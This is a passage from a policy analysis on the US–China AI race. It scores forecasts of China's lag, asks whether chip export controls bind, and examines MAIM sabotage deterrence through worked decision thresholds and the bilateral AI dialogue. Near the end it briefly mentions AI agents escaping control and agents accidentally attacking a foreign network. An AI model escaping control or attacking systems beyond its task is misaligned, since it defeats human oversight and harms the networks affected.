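| Around the end of 2024 | Heim: no immediate effect from controls, but the gap may widen with scale | Chips | No clear widening yet | First part right, second open |
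| March 2025 | Intelligence agencies: China aims to lead by 2030 | Classified and public evidence | Not due | Cannot be scored |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: six months behind in mid-2026 | Chips and recent models | Mostly 4 to 8 months | About right |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: 3 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 | Chips | About 2 million at the end of 2025 | On course |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: nationalisation begins in mid-2026 | Judgement | No public sign | Probably wrong |
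| June 2025 | Kessler: at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | Chips | About 800,000 | Too low, unless he excluded foreign parts |
| 2025 or 2026 | Sacks: six to nine months behind | Judgement | Mostly 4 to 8 months | Slightly long |
| January 2026 | Hassabis: months behind | Judgement | As above | Right but vague |
| Early 2026 | McGuire: Huawei at no more than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Chips | 3.8% on Epoch's estimates | About right |
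| For 2026 | State of AI Report: a Chinese model leads a major leaderboard | Test scores | First for coding, not overall | Disputed |
| June 2026 | Tang: a model as good as Mythos by the end of 2026 | Judgement | Not due | Open |

### Did the chip limits bind?

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that the limits on chips were not holding Chinese companies back, because they could build excellent models with the chips they had. McGuire and Heim expected the limits to matter later, when the best models needed more chips than a Chinese company could gather. If McGuire and Heim are right, China's lag should grow as the largest training runs get bigger.

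The US lead over China in AI had not clearly grown by December 2026. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* still puts it at six to seven months, close to the average since 2023. Results on individual tests vary enough to be cited as evidence that the controls have failed or that they have succeeded. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores and found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A month later, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

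The limits could have had an effect even if the lag stayed steady. McGuire notes that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies all complain of too little compute. These companies have a motive to complain because they want more chips, but they have also spent money buying weakened Nvidia chips in large numbers and renting others abroad. The shortage may have been mild at first. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, observed around the end of 2024 that chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in America, and that most of China's big technology companies had not raised their investment as American ones had. A mild shortage at first would fit McGuire's claim that the controls become more punishing with time.

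It is also possible that the limits are slowing China and that copying hides much of the effect. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that American laboratories have 16 times the compute of Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. That is four doublings of compute, each adding a little over three months to the lead. The institute attributes about six and a half months of catching up to distillation. At that rate, distillation has helped China as much as four times the compute would have.

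This explanation fits the facts, partly because its authors already knew the lag when they did the calculation. They also had little direct evidence of how much distillation helps. The ChinaTalk article puts the total benefit of following somewhat higher, since a follower can also buy training data a few months later for a fraction of the original price. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, similarly separate what China can do by itself from what it gets from the United States, and include smuggled chips in the second group.

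The next year could provide a better test, but the result may be hard to interpret. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning has cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, according to ChinaTalk, and Washington moved in November 2026 to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's lag could reach nine months. If it does, the limits on chips and on distillation will both be plausible causes, because they came at about the same time. An analyst could learn more by comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on rented chips with those that did not.

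McGuire also said it was "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 China would lack the compute to complete a leading training run in any reasonable time. Because he called this only "not impossible", he would not be wrong if it didn't happen. Whether the forecast comes true could also depend on whether compute is counted by company or for the whole country. Two million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 145 days, but a company with 200,000 would need four years.

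### The direction of the errors

The clearest errors before 2025 overestimated China's lag. Claims made after the release of DeepSeek's R1 were more accurate, probably because forecasters had a recent example to start from, and some of the errors since then have overstated China's progress. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans kept describing China as catching up or even winning throughout a year in which evaluations consistently showed it behind. She blames the lasting shock of DeepSeek and a tendency to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

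Chip-based forecasts predicted chip numbers fairly well. *AI 2027* and McGuire were both close, while Kessler was far too low unless he was counting something else. Chips were a less reliable guide to capability. Calculating from the compute gap alone gives a lag of 13 months, nearly twice the measured lag. Forecasts based on judgement were no more accurate until forecasters had seen R1.

Assuming that the lag would stay at its average of seven months would have beaten most of these forecasts. It would have come within about three months of most measurements in 2026, without any chip count. However, Epoch calculated that average after the fact, so a forecaster in 2023 could not have looked it up. No claim in the table shows a chip count improving on this assumption. But the assumption will fail when conditions change, for example if China loses its rented chips, and a chip count should be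 most useful then.

Fifteen claims are not enough to show which method is better. Several come from the same people, and the table includes only claims that attracted enough attention to stay on record. Many of the outcomes are estimates, including the number of chips in China. The people who made the claims often wanted a particular policy, which may have influenced their numbers. Intelligence agencies presumably have more precise forecasts, but outsiders cannot read or score them.

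Those who put China years behind underestimated a rival that was short of a key input, as the CIA did before the first Soviet nuclear test. The AI record is too short to show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, and studies of the nuclear record reach different conclusions on the same question. AI has also had no event like the Soviet test, which exposed the CIA's mistake within weeks. Historians could explain that mistake once the agency's files became public, and they may one day be able to do the same for the classified estimates of China's AI.

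## Acting on an estimate of a rival's AI breakout

An estimate of a rival's AI breakout time may be accurate enough for planning inspections but much too rough to justify an attack. The most drastic proposed use of such estimates is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in 2025.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on chips and power supplies among the possible methods. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the central prediction that no superpower would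 stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

### What the observer has to know

A threat of sabotage works only if the observing state knows that a project exists and roughly how close it is to a dangerous result. The rival must also believe that it is being watched, because a threat cannot deter a state that expects to escape notice. Nuclear deterrence demands less of the observer because a nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation can come afterwards, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds.

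MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and argues that MAIM's main weakness is its red lines, the acts that would trigger a response. A red line must be one that the rival has to cross to reach its goal and that the observer can monitor and explain clearly. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that stage to last months and to be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

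MIRI replies that a red line so close to the danger leaves almost no room for error. In the earlier example of AI speeding up its own development, an observer who noticed the project halfway through the research had less than two months left. The rival could also approach the line gradually, since AI already helps researchers and contributes a little more with each model. No single step would clearly justify an attack.

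Even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve a finished model with further training or better software around it. OpenAI had full access to its Astra model and still took 25 days to decide that it had reached the Critical level for cyber skills. A foreign government would have to make the same judgment without that access.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so governments need not rely on spies alone to monitor rivals. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to monitor the red line but can get them only by making a threat that already depends on that monitoring. The state could instead threaten the rival's ordinary AI companies, or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in, but MIRI expects rivals to resist such blackmail.

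Even a state that detected a project in time might fail to stop it. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer who discovers interference in a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample.

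A simple calculation shows why delay may not deter. Suppose a rival would gain G from a successful project and lose H if someone found and stopped it. If the rival puts the chance of being stopped at d, it does better on average by staying out only when dH is greater than (1 − d)G. If G is nine times H, d has to exceed 90%. An observer who found every project but stopped only 30% of them would have to threaten a loss more than twice as large as G. MIRI makes the same point without numbers, warning that MAIM would probably have to rely on wider punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. It also accepts that cautious leaders might give up at a lower risk of being stopped than this average-based calculation implies.

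Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is similarly doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja, responding to such critiques, claim in their title that deterrence is the best option available. If states are going to threaten each other's AI projects anyway, it makes sense to look for ways to stabilise those threats instead of rejecting MAIM for falling short of nuclear deterrence. But even if their prediction is right, the problem of observation remains, because a strong motive to act does not give a state the information to act well.

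MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but ordinary companies already do both, so governments would have to restrict much harmless work. The restrictions would also delay some of the benefits of AI. MIRI accepts that delay more readily than most governments would, since it wants to prevent advanced AI development altogether.

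### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that a rival will reach the dangerous capability if nobody stops it. Acting on a false alarm costs C, and failing to act on a real breakout costs L. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p)C and the expected cost of waiting is pL, so a government should act when

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed breakout would be nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

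The rule assumes that action always works and costs nothing when the breakout is real. An attack on another country's data centres would be costly in either case, and might fail. If it costs C regardless and has a chance s of preventing the loss, the government should attack only when

p > C / (sL)

If the losses stay the same but an attack has only a 30% chance of success, the threshold for attacking rises from 10% to 37%. If the chance of success is below about 11%, an attack isn't worthwhile even when the breakout is certain. The doubts about sabotage therefore affect how sure a government needs to be before it acts.

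Suppose an analyst reports that a rival with 500,000 hidden chips could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 19 months. An official wants to know whether the rival will have a dangerous system within two years. The analyst estimates the probability of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Probability | Minimum time read as a forecast |
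|---|---|---|
| The rival has decided to build the system | 30% | 100% |
| It gives the project all the chips | 50% | 100% |
| The work goes through without serious delay | 40% | 100% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP is enough for the dangerous capability | 50% | 50% |
| **All four** | **3%** | **50%** |

An official who hears "could in 19 months" as "will in 19 months" has unknowingly assumed that the first three conditions are met. That assumption raises the probability almost seventeenfold, past the 37% threshold, even though the evidence about the rival has not changed.

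The 3% is too low if the analyst has missed a faster route, such as stolen model weights. Adding a separate 5% chance of that raises the total to about 8%, which is still far below 37%. To get much closer to 37%, she would need direct evidence of the rival's intentions, which a better chip count wouldn't provide.

Two officials who agree on every figure in the table could still reach opposite decisions, because the answer also depends heavily on L and C, which no analyst can measure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the stakes as close to total, with permanent dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. If L is 1,000 times C, an attack with a 30% chance of success is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.3%, so almost any rumour would be enough to justify it. But an attack on a nuclear-armed state could itself lead to catastrophe, and if C is as large as L,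 an attack is never worthwhile under the same rule.

The minimum time still helps a government decide how long it can wait. If the rival needs at least 19 months and sabotage takes three months to prepare, the government has up to 16 months to look for better evidence, but only if 19 months really is a minimum.

### How accurate each use requires the estimate to be

The second formula also works for milder policies. In this table, the loss is 9 for a missed breakout and 1 for an attack, and the other figures are again invented.

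| Policy | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive attack | 1 | 30% | 37% |
| Tighter export controls | 0.05 | 10% | 5.6% |
| Inspections under an agreed limit | 0.01 | 50% | 0.2% |

If the probability of a breakout is 3%, the government should pay for inspections but do nothing else. At 8%, it should also tighten export controls. Other figures would change these thresholds, but a government generally needs less certainty to justify a cheap policy than an expensive one.

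Before a preventive attack, a government must know the rival's intentions, where the project is and how soon it will succeed. It must also be right the first time. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion of Iraq that Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, when it was too late to change the decision to invade.

Export controls can work despite larger errors in the estimate, partly because a government can revise them every year. An official mainly needs to know how much a control would slow the rival down, which can be easier to estimate than the date of a breakout. Taking away a third of a rival's chips makes a training run take 50% longer whether the rival started with 500,000 chips or a million. The official also needs to know whether the control affects anything the rival would otherwise have bought.

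Evidence on that last point can conflict. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was developing its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Chinese companies do not want the chip, banning it would hardly slow them. But the H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong suggest that Chinese companies may want the chips and that Beijing is blocking their import. An official could investigate this without an estimate of breakout time.

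Under a negotiated limit, the estimate has to show how much warning governments would get. Suppose inspectors visit every month, each visit has an independent 50% chance of revealing a violation, and governments need two months to respond. If breakout takes six months, four visits come early enough, and the chance that at least one reveals the violation is 94%. If breakout takes three months, only one visit comes early enough, and the chance falls to 50%. Weekly visits would raise it back to about 94%, provided that each was as thorough as a monthly one. Negotiators who suspect that their estimate is twice too long can protect themselves by sending inspectors more often.

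#### Why caution helps inspectors and endangers an attack decision

A cautious analyst might assume that the rival has a million hidden chips instead of 500,000, that it uses them at 50% of their rated speed instead of 40%, and that the dangerous system needs only 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Each assumption is plausible, but together they reduce the minimum time from 19 months to 69 days.

Inspection planners can safely use the 69-day estimate. If the rival needs much longer, the inspectors will have made some unnecessary visits. An estimate that is too long is a more serious error, because the rival could finish between visits or before governments could respond. But a very short estimate might lead negotiators to demand constant access that neither side would accept.

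For an official considering an attack, the same 69 days would seem to leave only a few weeks to decide. She would give up more than a year to gather evidence, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the rival. If the rival expects an attack based on worst-case assumptions, it may also hide more of its work or hurry to finish, and either response would make the next estimate more alarming.

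An analyst cannot control who reads her estimate, so a minimum breakout time meant for inspectors may reach officials who are considering an attack. She can reduce the danger by giving the likely date as well as the earliest one, as Walpole's analysts did for missiles in 1999, and by stating how likely the rival is to attempt a breakout.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to hold regular talks on AI. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". According to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In both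 texts, the governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had already held a first session. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* instead reports an American government plan to hold the first talks in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month.

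After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

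Neither side has publicly proposed a shared measure of computing power, a common test of dangerous capabilities or a joint estimate of breakout time. The nearest thing is a remark by Bessent, who said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help each government interpret the other's test results, but it would not oblige either to disclose its own.

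According to Yeni Şafak, the other topics Bessent has mentioned are AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These threaten both countries, and the governments could discuss them without revealing how close either is to a more capable system. The incident channel could help prevent a false alarm. For example, if an American company's agents accidentally attacked a Chinese network, Washington could use the channel to explain this quickly. It would be less useful against a covert project, because a government hiding one could lie.

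As a modest first step, the two governments could agree on how to state a country's total computing power. The total attributed to a Chinese government speech is ambiguous by a factor of two because it does not specify the precision of the arithmetic. The governments could remove that ambiguity without opening any data centres to inspectors.

The politics make anything more ambitious difficult. Bessent leads the talks for the United States, and his department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule restricting China's access to rented chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Washington issued the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. VOA reports that Trump said there that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but also called for care. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20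 summit in Miami.
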